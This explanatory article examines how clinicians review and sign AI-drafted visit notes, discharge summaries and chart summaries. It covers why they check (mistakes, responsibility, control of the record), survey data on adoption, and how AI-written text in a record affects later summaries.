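# Why clinicians insist on checking AI-written clinical summaries, and who is responsible for them

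## What AI clinical summaries are and where the human check takes place

An AI clinical summary is a text about a patient that a large language model drafts from a recorded consultation or from documents already in the patient's record. A large language model is the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and it produces text by predicting likely continuations. Doctors and hospitals use these drafts as visit notes, discharge summaries and overviews of long medical histories. Most clinicians who use them insist that a person check the text before anyone relies on it, because they want to keep control of the record, are responsible for what it contains, and expect new software to make mistakes. How clinicians check a summary depends on what kind it is and what they already know about the patient.

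### What a medical record is for

A medical record lets one clinician take over care from another, reminds a doctor what happened in a consultation, and serves as evidence if anyone later questions the care. MDU's *Effective record keeping*, advice from a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, describes all three uses. Managers, auditors and researchers also use records, according to Medical Protection's *The legal importance of good medical records*. Insurers consult them when a hospital submits a claim. The US rule on hospital records, *42 CFR 482.24* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a record to justify the admission and support the diagnosis.

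Any of these readers may need to know whom to ask about an entry. A pharmacist who doubts a dose needs to reach the prescriber, and a court needs the person who can explain the entry. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main US public insurance programmes, addressed this for hospitals in *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009). A hospital must have a way to establish who wrote each entry, and the author must take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. A doctor may not authenticate text that he cannot yet read, for instance because nobody has transcribed it, and a hospital may not treat an entry as approved because the doctor has not responded by a deadline. CMS wrote this long before language models drafted notes, but the situation is the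 same in that a clinician signs text she did not type.

### Three kinds of summary

The most widely used product is the ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Older dictation software typed what a doctor dictated, whereas a scribe has to interpret an ordinary conversation as well as transcribe it. For that reason, Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, warn against applying evidence from the older systems to scribes. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes Jeannine Urban's check-up at a Pennsylvania practice. At the end of the half-hour visit, her doctor showed her the scribe's summary, which had sections for her medical history, the examination findings, and an assessment and treatment plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and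 hot flashes.

Health systems tend to include the human check when they define an AI scribe. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes the output as a draft "for review and validation". *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the rollout at the Cleveland Clinic, describes a scribe as a tool that drafts a note for the clinician to review, edit and sign.

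A discharge summary covers a hospital stay. Suppose a woman spends six days on a ward with pneumonia. The model uses her admission note, daily progress notes, test results and drug chart to draft a page for her family doctor with the diagnosis, the antibiotic and its last day, and the date of a follow-up X-ray. Hospitals also generate versions for patients. These tools overlap with ambient scribes. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, explains that some scribes also draft discharge and referral letters.

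A chart summary condenses a patient's existing record for a clinician to read, for example before an appointment or when one nurse hands over to another. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested such summaries with 46 doctors and medical students, using invented patients. One chart held several years of outpatient notes from several specialties, which the summary reduced to a single narrative. Clicking any sentence in the summary opened the original note at the matching line. A provenance link is a connection like this, from a statement in the summary to its source passage.

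### How many hospitals and doctors use them

The best national figures are for the US. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 73% of hospitals used AI to document consultations, based on answers from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025, weighted for non-response. Fewer used it to write discharge summaries for patients (34%), summarise charts for nursing handoff (33%) or summarise them when a patient moved to another care setting (26%).

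Hospitals' use of generative AI, which produces new content such as text, has grown fast. About 77% of the hospitals used it for at least one purpose. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a figure of 31.5% for 2024. Because that title refers to tools integrated with the electronic record, the closer comparison is with the 2025 figure for integrated tools, 61%, which suggests that use about doubled in a year.

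In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 28% of physicians said they used AI to generate chart summaries, 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, according to AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be summed. The survey included 1,342 physicians, according to AMA's *Physician AI sentiment report*.

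British family doctors started later. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that of 1,003 who answered an online survey in August 2025, 14% used an ambient scribe and another 39% intended to adopt one soon. In Spain, Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues (2026) evaluated a scribe at the Quirónsalud hospital network after 16 months and 2.3 million uses (*Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*).

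The survey figures all count hospitals or doctors. They don't show the share of notes that a model drafted, which can be small. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers a network of emergency departments where half of the 329 clinicians used the scribe between May 2024 and June 2025, but AI drafted fewer than one in ten of the 315,242 notes.

### From source to signed record, and on to the next reader

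In *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, Gordon (2026), a family physician in Camden, New Jersey, says that at each visit she asks the patient's permission, starts an app on her phone and puts the phone on the desk. The scribe works from the sound in the room, so its account of the visit can only be as complete as that sound. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how these products work, Kuhn (2026) stresses how much the sound leaves out. The draft does not include a nod, a swelling that the doctor feels but does not mention, or reasoning she keeps to herself.

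Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript, and further processing assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker. Noise and overlapping voices produce wrong words. Speech assigned to the wrong speaker is harder to spot because the words are right. A doctor's question can appear as the patient's statement, and a father's heart attack can appear as the patient's own. Kuhn also cites research on home-health visits that found speech recognition did worse for Black patients than for White patients. That research did not test complete scribes, but it gives reason to expect that drafts will not be equally good for all patients.

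Next, a language model writes the draft from the transcript and formatting instructions. Its errors include hallucinations, which are statements the source does not support, and omissions, where clinically relevant information in the source is missing from the draft. Gordon mentions that scribes mistake "I do" for "I do not", an error that could reverse a patient's answer about chest pain. One of her patients had metastatic cancer but still did not believe it after several conversations with his doctors, and the scribe's note stated as fact that they had misdiagnosed him. In a study that Kuhn cites, 70% of the drafts contained at least one error. He considers omissions harder to detect because nothing in the draft points to them.

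AI usually drafts a discharge summary or chart summary from the existing record rather than a recording, so any mistake in the record can pass into the summary.

At Stanford, the setting of *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Microsoft's DAX Copilot drafts the history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan sections of the emergency note within minutes. Human validation means that a person checks an AI draft, and can correct or reject it, before anyone relies on it. Haimovich and Fazel say a clinician must verify medications, doses, allergies, negation, left and right, and the assessment and plan. Lack of time threatens this check, and Kuhn adds that a draft that reads as if a clinician wrote it may also discourage close reading.

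Reviewing a draft can also involve editing it. Gordon edits almost every note, including the accurate ones, to make her clinical reasoning clearer. Other doctors complain that the drafts are long and rigid, and Kuhn observes that for them the tool may only move the work from writing to revising.

The next step is sign-off, when the clinician accepts the text as an entry in the record, usually with an electronic signature. Stanford's note template also includes an attestation that the patient knew about the scribe and that the clinician reviewed the text. Neither a signature nor an attestation proves that anyone read the text carefully, since a hurried doctor can sign off without validating it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* therefore also requires the organisation to ensure that users review and approve the output before any further action.

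A clinician can also decline to sign. In the emergency network, clinicians started 17,780 recordings, and 13,400 of these led to a signed AI note. Doctors may have abandoned some of the other 4,380 for reasons unrelated to the draft, so the difference is not a rejection rate.

The note is hard to change after sign-off. CMS expects a hospital with electronic records to show how it prevents changes to an entry once the author has authenticated it. Gordon writes that most scribe companies delete the recording after a set period, and from then on nobody can compare the note with what people said. But Kuhn points out that vendors or health systems sometimes keep recordings, transcripts and drafts outside the clinical record.

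Once signed, the note becomes a source for the next clinician, and may become one for other software. Eileen Kim, who specialises in clinical informatics at the University of California San Diego, described to Gordon an overburdened doctor with no time to review a draft adequately. The draft goes into the chart, and a second AI tool reads it along with all the other notes. "And then it just propagates errors throughout the chart," she said. Haimovich and Fazel see the same danger for billing, audit and research data. The mechanism is plausible, but the scale of the problem is unclear. Gordon comes across wrong information in records all the time, and says she cannot tell how much of it comes from AI and how much from people.

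### Checking from memory and checking an unfamiliar record

Gordon could catch the false statement about her cancer patient because she had taken part in the conversations. Her memory was a source independent of the software, and consulting it took no time. Memory also helps with omissions, because a doctor who remembers discussing a fall can notice that the draft leaves it out. The check weakens as the hours pass, so a doctor who goes through a whole day's drafts in the evening remembers less to compare them with. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, wants records to be contemporaneous, which its *Annex - Extracts from Good medical practice* defines as made during the events or as soon as possible afterwards.

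Parambath and colleagues observe that someone who writes up a visit already has a mental picture of the patient, while a summary of a long record is often the clinician's first exposure to an unfamiliar history. A clinician in that position has to form the picture and check it at the same time. If the summary contains an unusual diagnosis, she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is real or the model made it up. If the summary leaves out an allergy, it reads as if the patient had none. She can check the summary only against the record, which she opened the summary to avoid reading. Provenance links make it faster to check the statements in a summary, but they don't help with omissions, because missing information has no statement to link from.

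Parambath and colleagues argue for this distinction more than they test it. Their participants rated the usability of an interface, and the team's affiliations include Abstractive Health, which makes summarisation software. Still, a clinician seems to have only the record to check an unfamiliar history against. The distinction is less clear for discharge summaries, which the three researchers group with visit notes because, they say, the author has taken part in the care. That is often only partly true. If the doctor who discharges the woman with pneumonia took over the ward yesterday, that doctor depends on the record for most of the six days as much as a stranger would.

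A visit note enters the record through sign-off, so at least one named person has had a chance to read it. A chart summary may only ever appear on a screen. A doctor could glance at it, see no allergy, prescribe penicillin and close the window. CMS tied its authentication requirement to entries in the record, and a summary that is only viewed is not obviously an entry. The doctor signs for any sentence she copies from the summary into her own note, but if she only acts on the summary, nobody has signed for it. Haimovich and Fazel found less evidence on outcomes for chart summaries than for ambient scribes. They want each summary to identify its source documents and their dates, and to separate documented facts from the model's interpretation.

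## The reasons clinicians give for checking

Dannenberg (2024), in *Text summarisation in healthcare to reduce workload*, asked eleven hospital clinicians in the Netherlands what they would need before they let software summarise their conversations with patients. They wanted a person to check the summary, and Dannenberg found three reasons: some did not want to give up control, they would be legally and ethically responsible for the text, and most expected a new system to perform poorly at first. Studies from 2025 and 2026, several of them with doctors who have used AI scribes, give good support to the worry about mistakes. They also show that clinicians feel responsible for what they sign, though it is less clear that this is why they check. Of the three reasons, control has the least evidence behind it.

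### The interviews at Erasmus MC

The work was a master's thesis in computer science at Delft University of Technology. Dannenberg invited 16 people at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, through his supervisor's contacts. Eight doctors and three nurse specialists accepted. They worked in lung medicine or in surgery, mostly for cancer, and had three to 25 years of experience. He held ten interviews, one with two nurses, between 20 December 2023 and 24 January 2024.

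Each interview was to start with the clinician's current paperwork, move on to what they would need from an AI tool and what would stop them using it, and end with a prototype. The prototype divided a text into topics, let the clinician drop the irrelevant ones, and had a language model summarise the rest. Dannenberg then labelled passages in the transcripts by what they were about and grouped the labels into themes. From the themes he drew eight requirements for a summarising system, including human validation.

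Interviewees wanted summaries checked for factual correctness. Numbers worried them most, and one lung doctor pointed out that a lung function of 2.3 litres instead of 3.2 is a problem. But they also said that a summary only had to be "good enough" to give them a head start. These views are compatible as long as someone reads the draft, because clinicians can tolerate a mediocre summary if they expect to fix it. The check therefore protects the patient and lets clinicians start using software that isn't very good yet.

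Dannenberg met the requirement by making the summary editable, which lets the clinician correct it, though she still has to read it. In a later version he added a list of the source sentences that contained numbers, so that she could compare them with the summary.

The thesis had only eleven participants, all of whom worked at one hospital, and nobody used the tool on real patients. The supervisor judged ten of them to be at least mildly positive about AI in healthcare and the other one neutral. If even people who like the technology want to check its output, sceptics presumably do too, although they might give other reasons. The interview guide asked whether AI should be "a tool, rather than a fully automated approach", which encourages participants to say yes. Dannenberg does not count how many people gave each reason. The language models he used are now several generations old.

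The prototype came last in the interviews, so much of what people said about checking was based on what they expected or had seen of ChatGPT. When one surgeon reached the demonstration, Dannenberg warned that the summary would be very bad and longer than the text it summarised.

### What two of the interviewees meant

The thesis prints the interviews in full, in Dutch, and the two quotations that carry the most weight look different in context.

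On control, Dannenberg quotes a senior lung doctor's worry that "we might be not able to fully understand what is happening anymore". In the transcript, the doctor was talking about the speed of AI development in general, and went on to discuss false information and whether hospitals will still need radiologists and pathologists. The same doctor was relaxed about notes, and wanted software to write up the consultation and the letter so that doctors only had to check that it was all correct. When asked whether the process could ever be fully automatic, the doctor said perhaps, and compared it to driverless cars, where people go through a process until they think the technology is good enough. Translation may make the point even less clear, because the Dutch verb *controleren* can mean to check as well as to control.

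The quotation given for responsibility as a reason to check is "I will always be responsible", from a surgeon with 25 years' experience. Dannenberg had just asked whether checking also had to do with regulation and with the surgeon always being the one responsible. The surgeon agreed, but distinguished liability from wanting to do the best for the patient. Liability sometimes crosses the surgeon's mind, but as a manager the surgeon is also liable for a department with 16 staff members and an unknown number of trainees, and does not go around checking them.

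That last remark is a problem for the argument from responsibility. The surgeon answers for other people's work and leaves most of it unchecked, presumably because those people have earned some trust. Being responsible for a text therefore can't be enough to make a person read every line of it. A minute earlier, the surgeon had said that software was different because checking it came from "naivety and ignorance" (in translation), and would fade once the system had proved reliable, whether that took ten uses or a thousand. The surgeon expected a few bad experiences to keep some of the checking in place. Dannenberg's second round of interviews, in May 2024, returned to how trust changes checking.

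Both doctors treated the check as something they might one day do without. The lung doctor thought responsibility would stay with doctors "for the time being". These two are only two people out of eleven, but they are the ones the thesis quotes on control and responsibility, and their comments about checking notes are mostly about reliability.

### Doctors who have seen the mistakes

The Rotterdam clinicians were mostly guessing how a summariser would perform. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten doctors in Ireland who had seen one in use. All were in their first year after qualifying and on a three-month rotation in orthopaedic surgery. They took part in simulated ward rounds. Each was the doctor in charge at least once and operated Heidi, a commercial ambient scribe, at least once. None had used a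 scribe before.

The doctors were impressed by the detail in the AI-written notes but still thought a doctor had to review them, because they had seen errors. One had read "axial dressing" where the team had said Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing. Another listed misspelled drugs, wrong doses and vague follow-up times as things to check before approving a note. "It's not at the level that you could trust it solely," this doctor said. The doctors also compared the drafts with their current notes, and one said a couple of typos were better than a handwritten note nobody can read.

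The junior doctors saw checking as a new job someone would have to do, though some expected it to take less time than writing the notes. One proposed that a single intern check and print all the notes while the others got on with urgent work. This would save time, but another participant said the team splits up on the round, and some doctors see patients on other wards. The intern could not check those patients' notes from memory.

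The simulation was limited because no patient could come to harm and there were fewer interruptions than on a real ward round. Ten first-year doctors in one specialty also can't represent their seniors, and Bracken, who did the interviews, researches AI documentation and acknowledges that her team may have favoured it. But the doctors based their reason for checking on something they had seen, so it is stronger evidence than the Rotterdam expectations.

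*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British family doctors who were using scribes with their own patients, 86% of whom used Heidi. About a third (32%) said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. The errors were insignificant or minor according to 52% of the doctors, while 14% rated them significant to critical. One doctor called the scribe great but said it needed "vigilant monitoring".

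Half of the same doctors were slightly concerned about medicolegal risk, and only 9% were very or extremely concerned. If fear of a lawsuit were the main reason for checking, one would expect more concern among doctors who correct so much. The researchers suggest that doctors treat the output as a draft that needs verification, which would explain how they can find errors, save time and still worry little about legal risk. But a doctor may feel safe because she checks, in which case liability could still be part of her motive. The survey did not ask why doctors corrected their notes.

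The survey results hint that errors aren't the only reason clinicians change their notes. More users said they corrected nearly all their notes (41%) than said they found errors often or always (32%). Some users must therefore be correcting nearly all their notes without often finding errors, much as Gordon changes drafts that are accurate. However, the answers are self-reported and come from volunteers on a doctors' website. The researchers warn that such early adopters may be biased towards the technology.

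Experience can also make people check less than they should. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, an interview study of physicians at a single site, most described their approach as "trust but verify". Some admitted they probably trusted the scribe too much. One assumed it was accurate in languages the physician did not speak and so could not check. Another trusted it more after using it, but had also learned to work around its limitations.

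*The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from 23 health workers in China, interviewed between September and December 2025. They trusted AI more when it was more accurate, and demanded greater accuracy for riskier tasks. Workers with longer service and higher professional titles trusted AI less. Only nine of the 23 used AI for record entry, so most of these findings concern other uses, such as image analysis and nursing plans. Still, they suggest that the link between performance and checking isn't limited to scribes or to Europe.

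### Who should answer for a mistake

Clinicians often talk about responsibility when they discuss these tools among themselves. *An Evaluation of AI-Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of online threads, quotes a commenter who tells colleagues always to proofread and warns that "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility".

Another points out that any system that rewards productivity discourages proofreading. A doctor can therefore believe she is responsible for every word and still not have time to check it.

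Not everyone accepts that signing a note makes the clinician responsible for its errors. A clinician in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, another study of online discussion, asks whether the fault lies with the person who read the note too quickly or with the developer whose software produced the error. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, 66 patients (64%) held physicians accountable for medical errors linked to ambient documentation, while 25 named vendors and 11 named hospitals. For security breaches, 77% held the vendor responsible. Patients seem to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the problem, and to assume that the doctor could have caught a mistake in the note.

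For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held three video focus groups at the Texas Medical Center in Houston in May and June 2025. The 19 participants included developers, clinicians, an ethicist and patient advocates. They disagreed about whether the treating clinician should take full responsibility when AI contributes to an error.

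Those who wanted to share responsibility pointed to problems that a clinician cannot see. One provider imagined a hospital that installs a model and doesn't monitor it. Six months later the model breaks, and clinicians start prescribing something wrong. On this view, the hospital should be responsible for the result. A doctor who reads one draft at a time would struggle to notice that drafts in general have got worse.

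Other participants argued that AI only supports the provider's decision. If responsibility is spread over several parties, patients may not know who is responsible for their care. A bioethicist added that if the provider is not responsible, then the AI is, which raises questions nobody is ready to answer. This seems too hasty, since the hospital or the vendor could also be responsible, and the opposing camp had those two in mind.

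A better argument on the same side was that providers are less likely to catch mistakes if nobody holds them accountable. Clinicians usually give responsibility as their reason for checking, but these participants saw it as a way to get them to check. The focus groups offer no evidence that it works, and the department head in Rotterdam, who is liable for colleagues but doesn't check their work, is a small counterexample. One clinician in Houston thought arguing about blame was unproductive and preferred to build systems that prevent errors.

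The groups discussed clinical AI in general, including risk scores and diagnostic support, so their views may not apply to summaries. Only five of the 19 participants were providers. The remarks on accountability that Ulizio and colleagues quote come from a group of eight, two of them providers. These remarks show what the arguments are, but not how many clinicians hold each view.

### What better software would change

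If a hospital wants to stop requiring review because its AI scribe has become very accurate, whether its clinicians should agree depends on why they were checking the summaries.

If clinicians check because drafts contain mistakes, making the drafts more accurate addresses their concern. The benefit of reading a draft depends on the chance that it contains a serious error, the chance that the reader notices, and the harm the error would do. In an invented example, if one draft in 20 had a serious error and a doctor caught half of them, she would prevent one error for every 40 drafts she read. At 26 patients a day, that is about one every day and a half. If only one draft in 2,000 had a serious error, she would read 4,000 drafts to prevent one, which would take about 154 working days. At some point the time would do more good elsewhere, and the surgeon in Rotterdam expected to reach that point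 eventually.

Responsibility is more complicated, because rules can work in two ways. A rule that holds the doctor responsible for errors gives her more to lose from each one, but this reason for checking also weakens as the software improves and makes fewer errors. Other rules require the review itself, however accurate the software is. Ulizio and colleagues mention a new Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, that requires health workers to review AI-generated records closely. A doctor in Texas would have to review even error-free drafts until the legislature changed the law, which it might do if the software improved.

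Dannenberg groups legal and ethical responsibility together, but the surgeon was right to separate them. Wanting the best for the patient is a reason to check only if checking helps the patient. If the review took ten minutes from the next consultation and almost never found an error, the same motive would be a reason against reviewing.

Clinicians also check drafts because control over the note is part of their role, and of their reasons for checking, this is the one that greater accuracy weakens least. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* describes the emergency clinician's new position as "reviewer, editor, and legal signatory" of a draft. An editor does more than correct mistakes. The Rotterdam surgeon writes about fifteen words where colleagues write a long text, but will record that a patient's daughter has recently died, to ask about it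 next time. Another surgeon there writes down how patients are doing emotionally and knows that some colleagues don't. A fully accurate draft could still be the wrong note for either surgeon. One of the British family doctors complained similarly that the notes miss "the uncertainty and art of general practice".

Software could learn some of this. The Rotterdam clinicians wanted it to adapt to how they write, and Dannenberg made that another of his eight requirements. A scribe that had learned the surgeon's habits might mention the daughter without prompting. The surgeon would then have less to change, but might still want to decide what goes in the record.

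## What clinicians mean by losing control of the record

A doctor who writes her own note decides what is relevant, how certain each finding is, which reasons to give for her decisions, and how to word the note. When a language model writes the first draft, it makes these four choices before she reads it. She can change any of them, but first she has to notice what she would have done differently. The idea of control was vague in the Erasmus MC interviews, but these four choices cover most of what clinicians in other studies worry about.

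### How an accurate draft can change the note

Take an invented case. A 54-year-old woman sees her family doctor about headaches, which have come on most afternoons for three weeks, since she started a job at a screen. She mentions a cold last month and a stiff neck after gardening. Her sister died of a brain tumour last year, and she asks three times whether she has one too. The doctor examines her, finds nothing wrong and tells her that a tumour is very unlikely. They decide against a scan for now, because it would probably not help and might turn up some harmless oddity that frightened her more. The doctor might write:

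> Afternoon headaches for 3 weeks, since starting a screen job. Examination normal. Almost certainly tension headache. Terrified of a brain tumour because her sister died of one last year. No scan for now because it is very unlikely to help and an incidental finding would make the fear worse. Back in 2 weeks, sooner if headaches wake her or she vomits.

An ambient scribe might draft:

> Patient reports headaches for three weeks, neck stiffness and a recent cold. Sister had a brain tumour. Neurological examination normal. Discussed tension headache and brain tumour as possible causes. Patient expressed anxiety. Did not order a scan. Follow-up in two weeks.

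Another doctor might treat the patient differently after reading the draft, even though every sentence in it is true and a provenance link could trace each one to something said in the room. A stiff neck with a headache can be a sign of meningitis, and the draft leaves out both the gardening and the new job, which is the most likely explanation. It lists the tumour next to tension headache as if the two were about equally probable. The lack of a scan looks like an oversight because the draft omits the reason for not ordering one, much as some discharge summaries list treatments without the reasoning behind them. "Expressed anxiety" is so general that it could describe many other patients.

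The reasons may also suffer because doctors do some of their thinking while they write. *AI Scribes*, a paper on how to evaluate these tools, calls the note a "cognitive artifact" and argues that a clinician who summarises a visit is also ranking what matters and testing hypotheses. A finished draft may let the doctor move on before she has thought of the case against a scan that she would have worked out while typing. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, a survey of family doctors, raises the same possibility. Neither paper measured the effect, and *AI Scribes* also acknowledges that the software may free clinicians to give the patient more attention.

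*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed online threads in which clinicians complained that AI prose "sounds nothing like me". The complaint is partly about pride, but style also carries information. A doctor who knows that a colleague rarely writes "terrified" will take the word seriously. Clinicians also find it harder to recall a patient from their own notes when the notes all look alike.

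Wording might affect treatment too. Three researchers argued in a medical journal that a summary's length, organisation and tone can influence a clinician's interpretation, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). In their example, a radiography report mentioned chills and a cough, and the summary added "fever", which made the symptoms fit a familiar illness. The added word is a small hallucination, so the example doesn't show that tone alone changes decisions.

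### Lost emotional tone at Kaiser

Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the US health system Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, uses an AI scribe made by Abridge. In a HealthDay (2026) story, he complained that it was poor at catching clinical nuance and emotional tone. He said that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say. They may talk very fast and jump between subjects, and a tidy summary of the content can make this speech look ordinary. Boyer and his colleagues end up correcting the notes.

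One of the 38 Australian doctors in a study described below similarly said that text alone would miss non-verbal communication. A draft could include everything the patient said but omit what the therapist was listening for.

Boyer is one therapist, and others at Kaiser may disagree. Kaiser Permanente's account of 7,260 physicians who used a scribe between October 2023 and December 2024 lists mental health among the specialties where use was more likely. But those users were physicians, and the account doesn't include what they thought of the notes.

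Boyer also worries about control of his working day. For now he can mostly ignore the scribe, and a spokesman said Kaiser does not require clinicians to use AI. But he fears that managers will book more patients because they expect the scribe to save time, which would leave him with more notes to correct. Kaiser's mental health workers in Northern California have sought limits on AI through union bargaining, according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*.

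### What Australian family doctors asked for

For *Collaboration, not Confrontation* (2023), Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and colleagues interviewed ten general practitioners in three Australian states. All had at least ten years' experience in medicine. None had used software that automates text in the record, so they had to imagine it when they answered. The interviewer explained the technology and, if anyone needed an example, described a discharge letter that the doctor has had no time to read or a new patient with a long history.

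The clinicians were mostly enthusiastic about automation, but some wanted a veto. One doctor in a rural practice would accept it "as long as I could give the final yes or no". He was particular about what he added to a patient's past history. He described writing a note as deciding "what I feel are the key points", and doubted that a program would pick the same ones.

Another wanted doctors to decide whether the system kept the recording of a visit or deleted it and left only the text they had approved. He worried that a full recording could be used against a doctor who had missed something the patient said. This control protects the doctor but may not protect the patient, who might want the recording to show what the doctor missed.

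The doctors also recognized that keeping control would take work. One asked what the point of AI was "if you still have to manually go through the whole document". Two others linked the wish for control to a system's early days, and one of them thought doctors could check less once the system made fewer errors. These two wanted control at least partly to guard against mistakes.

Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and Berkovsky (2025) followed this up with a prototype that imitated a widely used Australian record system. They asked 38 primary care doctors to try three tasks, each at three levels of automation, with invented patients.

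| Task | Low automation | Medium automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract information from a specialist's letter | Software highlights possible items; the doctor selects and confirms each one | Software lists all the items; the doctor picks the relevant ones and confirms once | Software preselects everything; the doctor can remove items, and review is optional |
| Summarise records | Basic summary of one document | Summary for a particular condition, drawn from the full record; the doctor can adjust the focus | Summary of the entire record with key points highlighted |
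| Turn speech into a note | Word-for-word transcript, which the doctor edits | Structured summary of the parts of the conversation the doctor selects | Complete structured note of the whole consultation, with decision support |

Medium automation was the most popular level for every task, chosen by 42% of doctors for extracting information, 32% for summaries and 31% for speech. The doctors rated each step up in automation as less safe. More than 70% considered low automation safe, or safe with caution, while 30–35% thought high automation was probably or definitely unsafe. One doctor wrote, "I still want to own and control the synthesis of records."

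Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this a clear preference for moderate automation, which is a generous reading. Their paper also tabulates preferences under different labels. In that table, the most common answer for every task was "more automated" (53%, 45% and 32%). Between 13% and 18% chose "less automated", so these doctors don't seem to have wanted to limit the software's role.

What separates the levels also depends on the task. They differ in how much the doctor has to approve in the extraction task, but mainly in how much of the record the software reads in the summary task. A doctor could prefer the middle level of the summary task because a summary for one condition is more useful. The doctors also had little time to form a view, since the median time to complete the tasks was under seven minutes for all nine combinations.

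The speech task is the most relevant to products now in use. An ambient scribe, which drafts a complete note from the whole consultation, is closest to high automation. Under medium automation, the doctor with the headache patient could have left the cold and the gardening out of what the software summarised, but with a typical scribe she has to delete them afterwards.

### Why people accept software they can adjust

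People outside medicine also want a final say. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to rely on a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even if it does better than they do. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict how each student had ranked on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They all learned that analysts had built a model for the task and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

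Among participants who could not change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use them instead of their own. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom people needed to adjust the model's predictions. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by either 10 or five percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust them by two. Permission to make even a two-percentile change was enough to persuade more people to use the model, though a change that small does little to correct a prediction that is off by 17.5 percentiles.

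In a third experiment, 818 people first did a practice round. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process. When they chose a method for a second round, 30% of them used the model with no changes, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it, so having some control at first apparently made people more willing to use the model unchanged.

In a further study, the researchers offered some participants another person's predictions instead of the model's. Being allowed to adjust the predictions raised the share who accepted them from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for the model's (46% to 69%). So a doctor who wants to edit an AI draft may also want to edit a note that a junior colleague wrote for her.

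Much of this does not apply to clinical notes. A student's rank has one right answer, but two good doctors can write different notes about the same visit. The participants had the same nine facts as the model, whereas a doctor who was in the room knows things the scribe could not hear. Dietvorst and colleagues say that large adjustments may improve accuracy when a forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks.

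This matters because people in the experiments often made the model's predictions worse. In the second round of the third experiment, participants who could adjust the predictions by at most 10 percentiles were more accurate than those who could adjust them freely. This result doesn't justify limiting how much a doctor may rewrite, partly because the participants had a few dollars at stake and no patient to look after.

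The experiments do point to a risk, though. They measured whether people would use the model, and people were willing to when they could change it even slightly. An edit button might reassure doctors in the same way, whether or not they read the draft closely enough to correct it.

### When another model reads the note

Anything the doctor fails to change goes on to later readers, some of which are now language models. Clinicians in the online threads expect colleagues to end up using AI to "parse other people's verbose AI-generated notes". In a preprint, *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how AI-written text in a record affects the next summary. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models wrote notes and had a model write, from each record, the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. They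 then altered the records and compared the results.

The researchers first added note bloat, the build-up of repeated text in a record. They inserted AI summaries of earlier notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record, and inserted the same amount of copied human text or boilerplate into other versions. At 50%, a second model rated the accuracy of the resulting discharge summaries 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied human text, and 0.43 points lower than with boilerplate. The effect was modest, about half as large as the variation between runs for a single summary. But all seven models tested produced text less similar to the doctor's own summary when the record contained AI summaries instead of copied human text.

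The content of the AI summaries caused this, since the results hardly changed when a model only reworded the copied human notes. With AI summaries in the record, the next summary was longer and made more claims that were absent from the doctor's version, though the share of claims that contradicted it barely changed. The researchers used the doctor's version as the standard, so some of the extra claims may well have been true. But the doctor had chosen to leave them out or had never considered them, and deciding what to leave out is the first of the four decisions.

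The second alteration concerned certainty. A doctor may mention the return of a cancer only because the patient keeps asking about it, and write that it is unlikely. A model may take this to mean that the doctor is seriously considering it. Liu and colleagues call it a diagnostic overcall when AI documents a possible diagnosis that the record doesn't support and a clinician would have omitted. The tumour in the headache draft is nearly an example. The researchers had a model add a diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to one note in each record and checked whether it reached the discharge summary.

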